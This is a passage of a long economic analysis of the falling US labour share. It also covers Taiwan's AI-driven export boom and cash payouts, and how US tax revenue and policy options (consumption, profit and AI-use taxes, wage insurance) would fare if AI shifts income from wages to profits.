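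The correction also does not change the pay of ordinary employees, such as a clinic's nurses. It raises the measured pay of surgeons, lawyers and fund managers who own their firms, most of whom were already near the top of the income distribution.

Relabelling employees as contractors can also hide an actual loss of income. Popular Information describes a proposed federal rule that would make it easier for employers to treat workers as independent contractors. It cites an Economic Policy Institute estimate that a typical construction worker loses up to $19,526 a year in pay and benefits when reclassified. Compensation of employees excludes contractors' earnings, so the 49.6 percent measure would fall by more than the worker lost. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, so it would not directly record the pay cut.

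### Trade, unions, market power and machines

Economists have proposed at least five causes for the real part of the decline: new technology, globalisation, the growing market power of large firms, weaker unions and an ageing workforce. They disagree about how much each contributed, and the evidence does not settle the question.

The New York Fed researchers divided the economy into fourteen sectors and looked at three periods: 1999 to 2004, 2007 to 2012 and 2019 to 2024. In each period, the payroll share fell because it fell within industries. Movement of output between industries contributed almost nothing, so a shift towards industries that pay out little of their revenue in wages does not explain the decline. A shift from manufacturing to health care or education should raise the labour share, because manufacturing has a lower labour share than either.

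Globalisation can still lower the share of income paid as wages within an industry. A company that moves its assembly line abroad and keeps the design and the brand at home pays less in American wages for each dollar of income it earns. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, which fits the timing of the first drop well. Nothing comparable happened to trade around the drop after the pandemic, so globalisation fits the timing of that drop badly.

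Union membership had been shrinking for decades before 2000 while labor's share of output stayed near 63 percent, so weaker unions can hardly explain on their own why the share began to fall when it did. They may help explain why later economic expansions failed to bring it back up, if workers could no longer use low unemployment to bargain for more. Recent events at the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, came too late to have caused much of the decline but could prolong it. Popular Information reports that the board could not issue new decisions for nearly a year and oversaw 30 percent fewer elections in 2025 than in 2024.

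The market power explanation fits the industry evidence better. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, one paying 70 percent of its value added to workers and the other 40 percent, so that the industry's labour share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows to three-quarters of the industry, the labour share falls to 47.5 percent, even though each firm still pays workers the same share of its value added. Economists call companies like the second one "superstar" firms. If they grow by being more productive, total output rises as the labour share falls, but if they use their size to raise prices, workers lose and output may fall too.

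If technology lowered labor's share of income in the United States, it should have had a similar effect in other countries with access to it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis documents a decline in the United States, in other countries and across various industries, according to an abstract quoted in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026). That suggests a cause such as machines or trade rather than something specific to American law. But data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) show that labor's average share in eleven other rich countries rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. Firms in Germany and Japan could buy the same robots and software, so either they used them differently or something other than technology caused much of the American decline.

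Automation and growing market power together seem the best guess for the United States, with trade adding to the drop after 2000. No single cause fits all the evidence, and nobody has a convincing way to divide the 11 points among the three. Because only some of these causes add to output, it is impossible to say how much of the $2.7 trillion workers would have had without them.

### Did the falling share raise wages?

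Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16 percent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. If that were right, the usual worry that AI will hurt wages by lowering the labour share would be backwards.

Automating more tasks lowers labour's share of income but may raise output per hour, and average pay rises whenever output per hour grows proportionally more than the share falls. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest pay depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises average pay.

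To find out where the United States stands, they fitted a formula like the two-input one in the discussion of full automation to 65 years of data. They did the same for eleven other countries over shorter periods. In all twelve they found the labour share too high to maximise pay. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, say) raises average pay by 2.4 percent. Since the share fell by about 0.1 percent a year,

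0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 percentage points of pay growth a year

which is about 16 percent of the total. In the other countries the share rose, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this held back pay growth by about 6 percent.

There is a serious problem with the 2.4. In its simplest version, with technology held fixed, their formula for pay is

pay per hour = λ × k^(1−λ)

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. Suppose k is $200, which is close to what their US estimate implies. Cutting the share from 60 to 59 percent then raises pay by 3.7 percent. Now measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, so that k is 0.2. The same cut in the share *lowers* pay by 3.2 percent.

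The economy is the same in both calculations. The formula assumes that one unit of capital can do what one hour of labour does, so choosing a dollar as the unit, rather than a thousand dollars, assumes that machines are extremely productive. Autor and Kausik's full equation adds a term for the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate from the data, but the term makes little difference for the United States. They convert yen, pounds and kroner into euros to make countries comparable, which doesn't settle whether a euro is the right unit. The main effect comes from the formula and depends very little on the 65 years of data.

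Applying the estimate to the recent past also gives a result that is hard to believe. The BLS share has fallen by 17 percent since 2000. If each 1 percent fall raised pay by 2.4 percent, it would have had to raise output per hour by 3.4 percent, and the whole fall would have raised output per hour by about 90 percent. Output per hour actually rose by about 61 percent, so everything else that happened in those years, including new investment and the spread of the internet, would have had to reduce it. (Autor and Kausik use a different measure of the share, which fell less, and their data end in 2019. Neither fact rescues an effect this large.)

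They also acknowledge that the theorem assumes competition. They would expect wages to fall directly if firms used market power to lower labour's share, with no gain in output to offset the fall. They accept that average pay can rise while some workers lose, and that a lower labour share increases inequality because few people own much capital.

The US record since 2000 shows that pay can rise while the labour share falls. The stronger claim, that pay rose *because* the share fell, needs better evidence than this.

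### AI's part so far

Very little of the decline in labor's share since 2000 can be due to today's AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics index, about two-thirds of the decline had happened by the end of 2019 and about four-fifths by 2024, when the share averaged roughly 54.8 percent. The remaining two percentage points came during the period in which businesses have used generative AI widely. If oil explains most of the drop in the second quarter of 2026, AI could account for little more than one point.

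Daco also dates most of the productivity gains behind the divergence to before the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and restraint in hiring after companies overhired during the pandemic recovery. Scheid, however, attributes the past year's productivity growth and falling labour share at least partly to AI. The productivity figures fit Daco's account better. Output per hour has grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the previous cycle but equal to the average since 1947. An AI boom large enough to move the national labour share would probably have pushed productivity growth above that average too.

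Daco thinks the labour share could keep falling below 50 percent as long as the gains stay concentrated in a few firms. "I don't think there's a floor," he told Roytburg. He sees a more hopeful precedent in the 1990s, when a handful of technology companies made the early investments and took the early profits, and cheaper software then spread through the economy and lifted wages. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the long decline in the labour share began within a few years of the boom.

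So far, AI's effect has been clearer in investment than in output. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of about $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year until 2023. The national accounts add an imported server's price to investment and subtract it as an import, so buying the server adds nothing to US GDP. American firms hope to earn the money back by using the servers, but the wages and profits from building them go to the exporting countries.

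## Taiwan: an AI export boom and what reached households

Many of the AI servers that American firms import come from Taiwan, where AI has already raised GDP substantially. Taiwan's statistics office (DGBAS) expects real GDP to grow 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). That is faster growth than Tabarrok's techno-optimist assumes for the United States. Pay is growing much more slowly than output, even though unemployment is low and machines have not replaced workers on a large scale.

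### Where the growth came from

The first two columns below come from the 2025 annual report of Taiwan's central bank, 中央銀行, and the third from the DGBAS forecast.

| Real change, percent | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 5.3 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Exports of goods and services | 8.7 | 31.8 | 24.0 |
| Private investment | 6.7 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| Private consumption | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

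In 2024, imports grew so much that trade reduced GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points. In 2025, exports added 20.0 points and imports subtracted 13.4, so trade contributed 6.7 of the 8.7 points of growth. Imports are large partly because Taiwanese factories buy many of their parts and machines from abroad.

Almost all the export growth was in electronics. Goods exports rose by 34.9 percent in 2025, and electronics and communications products went from 65.2 to 74.0 percent of the total. These figures imply that electronics exports grew by 53 percent and all other exports by less than 1 percent. Not all of those electronics were for AI, though, and the central bank notes that American customers also bought early to avoid tariffs.

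In 2026 the boom has spread to domestic investment, as chipmakers build new plants. In the third quarter, GDP was 14.39 percent higher than a year earlier, with investment contributing 6.41 percentage points and trade 4.84, according to 黃 (2026), in *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*. Manufacturing grew by 21.4 percent, and finance, helped by heavy share trading, grew by 19.0 percent. Hotels and restaurants grew by 1.5 percent.

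### What happened to pay

Taiwan's average regular wage, which excludes bonuses and overtime, rose by 3.09 percent in 2025 to NT$47,884 a month (about US$1,500). After inflation the rise was 1.40 percent, and Focus Taiwan's *Regular wage growth hits highest in 26 years in 2025, beating inflation* (2026) reports that it was the largest since the late 1990s. Total monthly pay, helped by bonuses, rose by 2.21 percent after inflation, according to the central bank's overview of the year, *國內經濟情勢概述*.

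When one industry is booming, average income can differ greatly from what a typical person receives. 卡優新聞網's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026) reports DGBAS figures for disposable income that include a median, which shows what happened to the person in the middle. Disposable income covers all sources after taxes and benefits, so its median is only a rough substitute for a median wage.

| Taiwan, 2025 | Change after inflation, percent |
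|---|---|
| GDP | 8.7 |
| Average disposable income per person | 5.6 |
| Average monthly pay, with bonuses | 2.2 |
| Median disposable income per person | 1.5 |
| Average regular monthly pay | 1.4 |

(The two income rows are the published increases of 7.4 and 3.2 percent, less consumer price inflation of 1.66 percent.)

The average rose far more than the median, which usually means the largest gains went to people near the top. But the richest fifth of households had 6.17 times the income of the poorest fifth, down from 6.35 times in 2024. Both can be true if a higher minimum wage helped the poorest while the middle got little.

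Paid employment barely grew in 2025, although electronics exports grew by half. The Ministry of Labor counted 9.435 million employees, 41,000 (0.4 percent) more than the year before. There were not many people left to hire, since unemployment averaged 3.35 percent, a 25-year low according to Focus Taiwan's *Unemployment rate drops to 25-year low in 2025* (2026).

Late that year, AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2025) still described domestic demand outside high technology as weak. The stronger consumption forecast for 2026 suggests that more of the money is now reaching households, partly through dividends and share prices.

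### How much of the added output became pay

Before adjusting for inflation, Taiwan's GDP rose by 11.5 percent in 2025, from about NT$25.7 trillion to NT$28.7 trillion. Payroll rose by about 4.4 percent, which combines the increase in average pay, consumer price inflation and the small increase in the number of employees. The part of the added output that went to workers is then

labour share × growth in labour income ÷ growth in GDP

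Assume that compensation of employees was 45 percent of GDP in 2024, roughly its level in Taiwan's national accounts in recent years, and that it grew as fast as payroll:

0.45 × 4.4 ÷ 11.5 = 0.17

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | NT$ trillion | Percent of the rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +2.96 | 100 |
| Compensation of employees | +0.50 | 17 |
| Company surplus, depreciation, self-employed income and taxes on production | +2.46 | 83 |

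On these figures, compensation fell from 45 to about 42 percent of GDP in a single year. The estimate is rough, because the pay survey does not cover every employee and may miss some chip company compensation, such as shares. But a moderate error would not change the conclusion, because compensation would have had to grow by 7.7 percent for workers to have received even 30 percent of the added output.

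Some of the rest may still reach workers later. The central bank attributes part of the 2025 pay rises to listed companies' good profits in 2024. If pay follows profits by about a year, the labour share will always look low in a single year of very fast growth.

The split of the 83 percent between surplus, depreciation and taxes is harder to estimate, but saving gives a clue. National saving, the income that households, companies and the government do not consume, rose by NT$1.89 trillion, almost two-thirds of the rise in GDP. Investment in Taiwan rose by only NT$0.34 trillion, and the other NT$1.55 trillion went into assets abroad. DGBAS expects saving to exceed domestic investment by NT$11 trillion in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's excess savings forecast to top NT$11 trillion in 2027*. In its essay, Citrini feared that households would be unable to buy what machines produced.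 Taiwan has avoided this problem by selling abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### Profits that belong to foreigners

Part of the surplus belongs to people outside Taiwan. Foreign investors have held around 70 percent of the shares in Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the country's largest company, for years.

Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income they pay to foreigners. Taiwan's GNI is larger than its GDP because residents own so many foreign assets, but the gap shrank from about NT$970 billion in 2024 to NT$810 billion in 2025. GDP grew by NT$2.96 trillion, and GNI grew by roughly NT$170 billion less. The gap is a net figure, so larger dividends to foreigners are only one possible reason it shrank.

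GNI also includes some retained profits that belong to foreign shareholders. Suppose a chipmaker earns NT$100 and pays out NT$30 in dividends, and foreign funds hold 70 percent of its shares. The funds receive NT$21, which the accounts subtract from Taiwan's income. Their share of the retained NT$70 is NT$49, but that still counts as Taiwanese saving, because the accounts assign retained profits to foreigners only when the owner holds a large stake, as a parent company does. GNI can therefore overstate how much of a boom belongs to residents.

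The government can still tax these profits where the company earns them, whoever owns the shares. Foreign ownership of a domestic chipmaker is therefore a smaller obstacle to funding a transfer to workers than having no domestic chipmaker.

### NT$10,000 per person

From November 2025 the government paid NT$10,000 (about US$320) in cash to every resident citizen and some foreign residents. The legislature had ordered the payment in a special act that began as an aid package in response to American tariffs. The act allowed the government to use earlier budget surpluses or to borrow.

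The payment went to about 23.5 million people and cost roughly NT$235 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP and, on the estimate above, about 2 percent of national compensation. It probably helped raise growth in household spending from 0.7 percent in the third quarter to 3.5 percent in the fourth, though tax cuts on cars and appliances and a rising stock market also contributed.

The cabinet has proposed another NT$10,000 payment for 2027, this time explicitly as a shared "AI dividend". It would cost NT$235.7 billion and come out of the ordinary budget without net borrowing, according to 台灣好新聞's *國民黨突破「綠白合」 立院三讀「普發2萬元」* (2026). On 20 November 2026, the legislature passed the opposition Kuomintang's bill for NT$20,000 instead, by 50 votes to 46. That would cost about NT$471 billion, and the government would have to borrow most of it because the 2025 budget surplus was only NT$86 billion. On 4 December,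 Premier Cho Jung-tai refused to countersign the act, according to 張's *立院普發2萬條例 卓揆任內第11度不副署* (2026). Under the constitution, the president needs the premier's signature to promulgate a law.

Although Taiwan's economy is growing at 13 percent, a dispute over 1.6 percent of GDP matters because the government can spend only the part of the boom that it collects. In the debate, the ruling-party legislator Chuang Jui-hsiung said that tax revenue from January to October 2026 was NT$850 billion higher than a year earlier, according to 報新聞's *普發現金2萬特別條例三讀 50票贊成46票反對* (2026). Local governments get NT$460 billion of that under a new revenue-sharing law, and the central government keeps NT$390 billion. The NT$10,000 payment would take 60 percent of the central government's share. Chuang complained that defence, health insurance, long-term care and child benefits had all been promised money from the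 AI dividend, as if it would never run out.

Replacing wages would take far more money than the cash payment provided. Total pay in 2025 averaged about NT$63,400 a month, or NT$760,000 a year, and that annual figure is 76 times the payment. The whole NT$235 billion could have paid an average wage for one year to about 310,000 people without work. Taiwan had 398,000 unemployed people that December, when unemployment was the lowest for any December in 25 years. All NT$850 billion of extra tax revenue would cover only 7 percent of national compensation.

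| Use of the money | NT$ billion a year |
|---|---|
| NT$10,000 for everyone | 235 |
| NT$20,000 for everyone | 471 |
| Average pay for a tenth of employees | 720 |
| Average pay for a quarter of employees | 1,790 |

Taiwan could afford the NT$1.79 trillion in the last row, which is about 6 percent of 2025 GDP and less than the NT$2.46 trillion by which incomes other than compensation grew that year. But collecting it would require much higher taxes on profits, whereas the cash payments so far have needed no new taxes.

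Whether Taiwanese workers needed compensation for 2025 depends on what would have happened without AI. The central bank puts average growth over the past decade at 3.8 percent. If GDP would have grown at that rate without AI, with the labour share staying at 45 percent, Tabarrok's formula gives a required transfer of 0.9 percent of GDP, which happens to be almost exactly what the cash payment cost. However, a constant labour share implies that workers' real income would have risen by 3.8 percent without the boom, which is hard to believe when a 1.4 percent rise in regular pay was the best in 26 years. More likely, the boom left workers as a group slightly better off, and the payment added to that gain.

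### Countries that buy AI instead of selling it

Taiwan earns money by making AI equipment, and it would earn just as much if AI replaced no workers. The companies that rent the computing power pay for that equipment, partly from wages they hope to save. If AI displaces workers, many of the lost wages will be in other countries, while some of the resulting income will appear in Taiwan's GDP.

For a country that imports its AI, much depends on the price. In a hypothetical case, its firms replace $100 billion of annual pay with AI services from abroad, and the displaced workers find no other jobs.

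| Cost of the foreign AI, billions of dollars | Change in GDP | Gain to domestic firms and their customers | Part of the lost pay that gain could cover, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | −90 | 10 | 10 |

Firms would buy the AI in every row, but in the last row, taxing away the whole domestic gain would restore only a tenth of the lost pay. In a country that made its own AI and chips, most of the $90 billion would go to other domestic companies, and the government could tax it. High AI prices therefore reduce national income in a country that buys AI, while in a country that sells it they mainly affect how income is distributed.

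A country that imports AI can recover some of what it spends if its residents own shares in foreign AI companies. Taiwan is building up such holdings quickly because it invests so much of its surplus abroad. Countries with growing AI import bills will find this harder, because they have to pay for the imports by exporting more of something else or by selling assets.

Taiwan's own windfall is not secure either, because it depends on the investment plans of a few American companies, chiefly Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Their planned spending for 2025 rose from about $320 billion to more than $400 billion during the year. DGBAS lists American export controls on AI and local opposition to data centres among the risks to its forecast. Taiwanese firms also use AI, so office workers there could lose their jobs too. If the data-centre boom ended before that happened, the extra tax revenue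 would be gone by the time it was needed to replace their wages.

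## The US federal budget when income moves from wages to profits

Like Taiwan's government, the US government can support people who lose their wages only with money it collects or borrows. It collects most of its revenue from people's pay and taxes profits more lightly, so revenue could lag behind output if AI moves income from wages to profits. At roughly today's tax rates, the extra revenue would replace lost take-home pay only if AI added almost six dollars of output for every dollar of pay it removed.

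### Where federal revenue comes from

The table covers the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The figures are from the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

| Source | Billions of dollars | Percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,369 | 53 |
| Payroll taxes | 1,523 | 34 |
| Corporate income tax | 293 | 7 |
| Customs duties and excise taxes | 239 | 5 |
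| Estate and gift taxes, fees and other | 62 | 1 |
| Total | 4,485 | 100 |

Wages are subject to payroll taxes and are also the largest part of the income covered by the income tax. Taxes on purchases bring in very little because the federal government has no general sales tax.

The government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). It therefore borrowed 27 cents of every dollar it spent, before AI had displaced workers on a large scale.

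Higher profits do not necessarily bring in more tax. US corporate profits have been growing rapidly, yet corporate tax receipts fell in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). They had already fallen by 15 percent in fiscal 2025, partly because a law passed in July 2025 let companies deduct more of their investment (CBO, *Monthly Budget Review*, 2025). Heavy spending on AI equipment presumably makes these deductions larger. Some of the revenue is only delayed, since a company that deducts a server's cost today cannot deduct it again later.

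### Tax rates on labour and capital

An effective tax rate is the share of their income that people actually pay in tax. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites official estimates for 2022 of 20.6 percent for all households together and 25.9 percent for the richest fifth. These rates include income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes.

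For the capital income that AI adds, they assume a rate of only 15 percent, built up in steps:

- New equipment that earns just enough to justify buying it pays about 6 percent, and new buildings pay about 21 percent. They use 10 percent as a rough average.
- Income from existing assets, and profits above what investors needed, pay more. The company pays 21 percent, and shareholders pay roughly 9 percent of what is left, because they can put off selling their shares and their heirs escape tax on earlier gains. Together that is 1 − 0.79 × 0.91, or 28 percent.
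- If half of the new income is of each kind, the average is 19 percent. They lower it to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

The split between the two kinds of income is a guess, and the rate depends heavily on it. If most AI profits go to a few dominant companies, the rate should be closer to 28 percent.

### When $1 trillion of wages becomes profit

Suppose AI moves $1 trillion a year from wages to profits and total output stays the same. At the average tax rate of 20.6 percent, the government collected $206 billion from those wages and workers took home $794 billion.

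| Tax rate on the profit, percent | Revenue, billions of dollars | Change in revenue, billions of dollars | After-tax profit, billions of dollars | Added output needed to restore pay, trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | −146 | 940 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 150 | −56 | 850 | 5.7 |
| 28 | 280 | +74 | 720 | 2.6 |

If profits are taxed at 15 percent, the government loses $56 billion, about 1 percent of federal revenue. The owners keep $850 billion after tax. That would more than cover the $794 billion in take-home pay that workers lose, but under the tax system it stays with the owners.

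To restore workers' take-home pay and protect its own budget, the government would need $794 billion for workers plus the $206 billion it used to collect from their wages, or the full $1 trillion. With no added output, it would have to tax the new profit at 100 percent.

Growth lowers the rate it needs. If all the added output also goes to profits,

tax rate needed = lost wages ÷ (lost wages + added output)

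A rate of 15 percent would be enough only if AI added $5.7 trillion of output, or 17 percent of today's GDP. Replacing half of take-home pay would require about $3 trillion. The tax rate on labour does not affect the figure for full replacement, because a higher rate raises the government's loss and lowers the workers' loss by the same amount.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, capital income is $10.9 trillion higher than without AI. Taxed at 15 percent, that increase would raise about $1.6 trillion. Office workers would lose about $3.1 trillion of take-home pay, and extra tax from better-paid builders and drivers would roughly offset the tax office workers no longer paid. Existing taxes would therefore cover about half of the lost take-home pay. A 28 percent tax on the added capital income would cover nearly all of it.

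### Four paths for the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues examine how AI would affect the federal budget over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. They start from the official projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent. That projection already includes a small boost from AI, so their four scenarios describe effects beyond that boost.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Fall in number of workers, percent | Who receives the added income | GDP after 30 years, percent above projection | Debt after 30 years, percent of GDP |
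|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | 0 | Everyone, in proportion | 16 | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | 0 | Richest fifth | 16 | 126 |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 | 2 | Richest fifth | 16 | 126 |
| Jobs go for good | 1.0 | 6 | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 35 | 126 |

Debt rises from today's level in every row. It rises less when inequality grows, because the richest fifth pay a higher average tax rate. In the last row, output grows much faster but the debt is no lower, because all the added income goes to capital and is taxed at 15 percent. If it were taxed at 25.9 percent instead, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP.

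When everyone gains, debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than projected. Of those points, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and few come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Spending lags partly because Social Security pensions rise with prices once a person has retired, so faster wage growth leaves existing pensioners further behind workers. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as on defence and education, falls from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP.

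Dynan and colleagues warn that this gain may be smaller than it appears. Congress has kept most such spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, and it would probably do so again. Money spent to keep pensions and school funding in line with a larger GDP would not be available to displaced workers.

In the harshest scenario, however, taxes could cover the lost pay. If compensation is half of GDP and the missing 6 percent of workers would have earned average pay, they lose 3 percent of projected GDP. Owners of capital receive that 3 percent plus the added output, which is 35 percent of projected GDP. A 15 percent tax on the total raises 5.7 percent of projected GDP, or 5.1 percent after subtracting the tax those workers would have paid, while their lost take-home pay is 2.4 percent. The result is favourable because output grows a great deal while few people lose their jobs. Replacing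 their take-home pay would still use nearly half of the money that was reducing the debt.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) looks only ten years ahead and includes some of the costs that Dynan's group leaves out. It finds that an exceptionally large productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But more than half of that gain could disappear if people live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers need income support, income shifts to lightly taxed capital, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race raises defence spending.

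Slower growth would leave even less money to share. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would bring in $834 billion by 2036, about a fifth of that year's projected deficit. The government would probably collect less if the added income went mainly to capital. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has also warned of this.

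### How far the labour share can fall before revenue does

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) thinks these worries are exaggerated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before federal tax revenue dropped below its starting level.

The starting year has a labour share of 57 percent, a 17 percent tax rate on labour income and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which is also about 17 percent of GDP. GDP then grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, about 4.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. In outline,

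revenue = GDP × [0.17 − 0.17 × (0.57 − labour share)]

The first 0.17 is revenue as a fraction of GDP and the second is the tax rate on labour. After a year, GDP has grown from $27.7 trillion to $28.9 trillion, and revenue would be $4.91 trillion if the labour share had not changed. If the share drops to 52 percent,

4.91 − 0.17 × 0.05 × 28.9 = $4.67 trillion

which is just below the starting level. To keep revenue from growing, the share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF says this "borders on implausible".

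The formula overstates the revenue loss because it leaves out tax on income that moves from wages to profit. If that profit were taxed at 15 percent, the government would lose only 2 cents of revenue for each dollar that moved. But the formula also leaves out any spending on the people who lost pay. The next table includes a tax on the profit and adds support worth half of lost pay.

| Year | Labour share at which revenue falls below its starting level (ITIF), percent | With profits taxed at 15 percent | With profits taxed and half of lost pay replaced |
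|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 47 | none | 54 |
| 10 | 21 | none | 45 |

(The last column shows when revenue, after paying for the support, falls below its starting level. "None" means that revenue stays above that level whatever the labour share.)

ITIF is therefore right that a falling labour share need not shrink the tax base. The cost of support threatens the budget much more. With that cost included, a fall in the labour share of just over one percentage point a year for ten years would use up all the revenue growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labour share falls three or four times as fast.

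The test is also too easy to pass, because revenue of $4.7 trillion in the tenth year would be only 11 percent of GDP and inflation would have reduced its buying power. With real growth of 2 percent a year, the 45 percent in the last row becomes 51 percent, which is close to the current labour share by some measures.

ITIF expects no such decline because workers displaced by earlier technologies moved into other jobs. The model does not test this premise because the labour share is an input. Dynan and colleagues cite two less reassuring precedents. Ten years after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or have no job. In places that lost factory work to Chinese imports in the 2000s, employment eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce.

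### From taxing labour to taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that governments should move from taxing labour to taxing consumption as AI takes over work. They recommend shifting to taxes on AI capital later, if AI systems come to use most of the economy's output themselves.

Raising taxes on wages eventually stops working. People work less when they keep less of their pay, so there is a limit to what such a tax can collect:

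maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε is the percentage by which people increase their hours when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of GDP at a labour share of 60 percent. At a labour share of 20 percent, the limit is 18 percent of GDP, about what the federal government collects today from all its taxes, and reaching it would require a 91 percent tax on wages.

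A consumption tax applies when people spend income from any source or wealth they already own. It also leaves the return on saving unchanged. Suppose someone can spend $100 today or invest it and spend $110 next year. With a 25 percent sales tax, the money buys $80 of goods now or $88 next year, which is still 10 percent more. A 25 percent tax on investment income would instead cut the return to 7.5 percent, so people would save less and firms would have less to invest.

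Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all US taxes, including state and local ones, would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. As with Tabarrok's proposal, people living on benefits would need larger payments to cover the tax.

Timing is a bigger problem for displaced workers. If owners spend 40 percent of a $1 trillion profit in the first year, a 25 percent consumption tax collects only $80 billion that year. The other 60 percent goes untaxed until the owners spend it, possibly decades later. The government could borrow against that future revenue, but it already has a large debt.

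### Taxing profits and capital

Taxing profits directly brings in money sooner, but higher rates can discourage investment. ITIF argues they would slow spending on AI infrastructure and research while China invests heavily in both. How much investment would fall depends on which profits the government taxes.

Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns 8 percent a year, and it earns 20 percent. The 8 percent is the normal return, and economists call the other 12 points rent. A tax that took half of the rent would leave investors with 14 percent, so they would still build. A tax on the normal return would stop projects that were barely worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing rents heavily, especially if a few companies come to dominate AI.

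Rents are hard to identify. If nine AI companies fail and the tenth earns an enormous profit, part of that profit compensates investors for the risk of backing one of the nine. If a government taxed the whole profit, fewer people would be willing to fund new AI companies.

Companies can also move profits abroad on paper. An American AI company could transfer its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary to use them. Its American profit would shrink even though its customers and computers had not moved. Dynan and colleagues conclude that a country raising its tax rates alone would collect less revenue and lose more growth than one that acted with others. A consumption tax is harder to avoid this way because it depends on where the customer lives.

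Consumption taxes would raise little revenue, however, if hardly any output reached consumers. A few owners who already had everything they wanted might reinvest nearly all their profits, or AI systems might use the output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of AI capital a year, the assumed rate at which people discount the future. Slightly different assumptions give 11 percent, so the model is more useful for choosing the kind of tax than for setting its rate.

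### Taxing AI use

Several proposals would tax AI directly, by charging for computing power, robots or the tokens (small pieces of text) that a language model produces. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on a household's chatbot subscription like any other consumption tax, but they would exempt business use until AI systems themselves absorb much of the economy's output. A tax on a hospital's use of AI to read scans, for example, raises the cost of care and may lead the hospital to choose a worse method.

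That exemption would leave most of the AI that replaces workers untaxed, since employers are the ones who use it. A tax on business use could be worthwhile if the aim were to slow displacement, as with the automation tax in the layoff model, or to encourage inventions that help workers. But if the tax discourages AI use, it also raises less money for displaced workers.

Collecting such a tax would be difficult too. If it applied only to profits from AI, the government would have to decide which companies counted as AI companies, or how much of a bank's profit came from AI. An ordinary tax on profits avoids this problem because it applies whether the profit comes from AI, oil or a popular brand.

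### Policies that hold up across the scenarios

Since nobody knows which scenario will happen, Dynan and colleagues look for policies that would be useful in several. One is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid for training, and for people aged 50 and over it covered half of any drop in pay for up to two years after they found new work. Workers laid off since July 2022 cannot join it.

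Such wage insurance would pay $10,000 a year to someone who went from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one. Studies of the old programme found that it helped people return to work sooner without clearly lowering their later earnings. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who never find another job. They would have to rely on unemployment insurance, which typically pays half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, replacing at most a quarter of a year's pay.

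The other policy is for the government to start buying company shares on a small scale through a public investment fund. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that their shareholders receive more, and the fund would make the public one of those shareholders. The fund could lose money, and politicians might interfere in how it invests.

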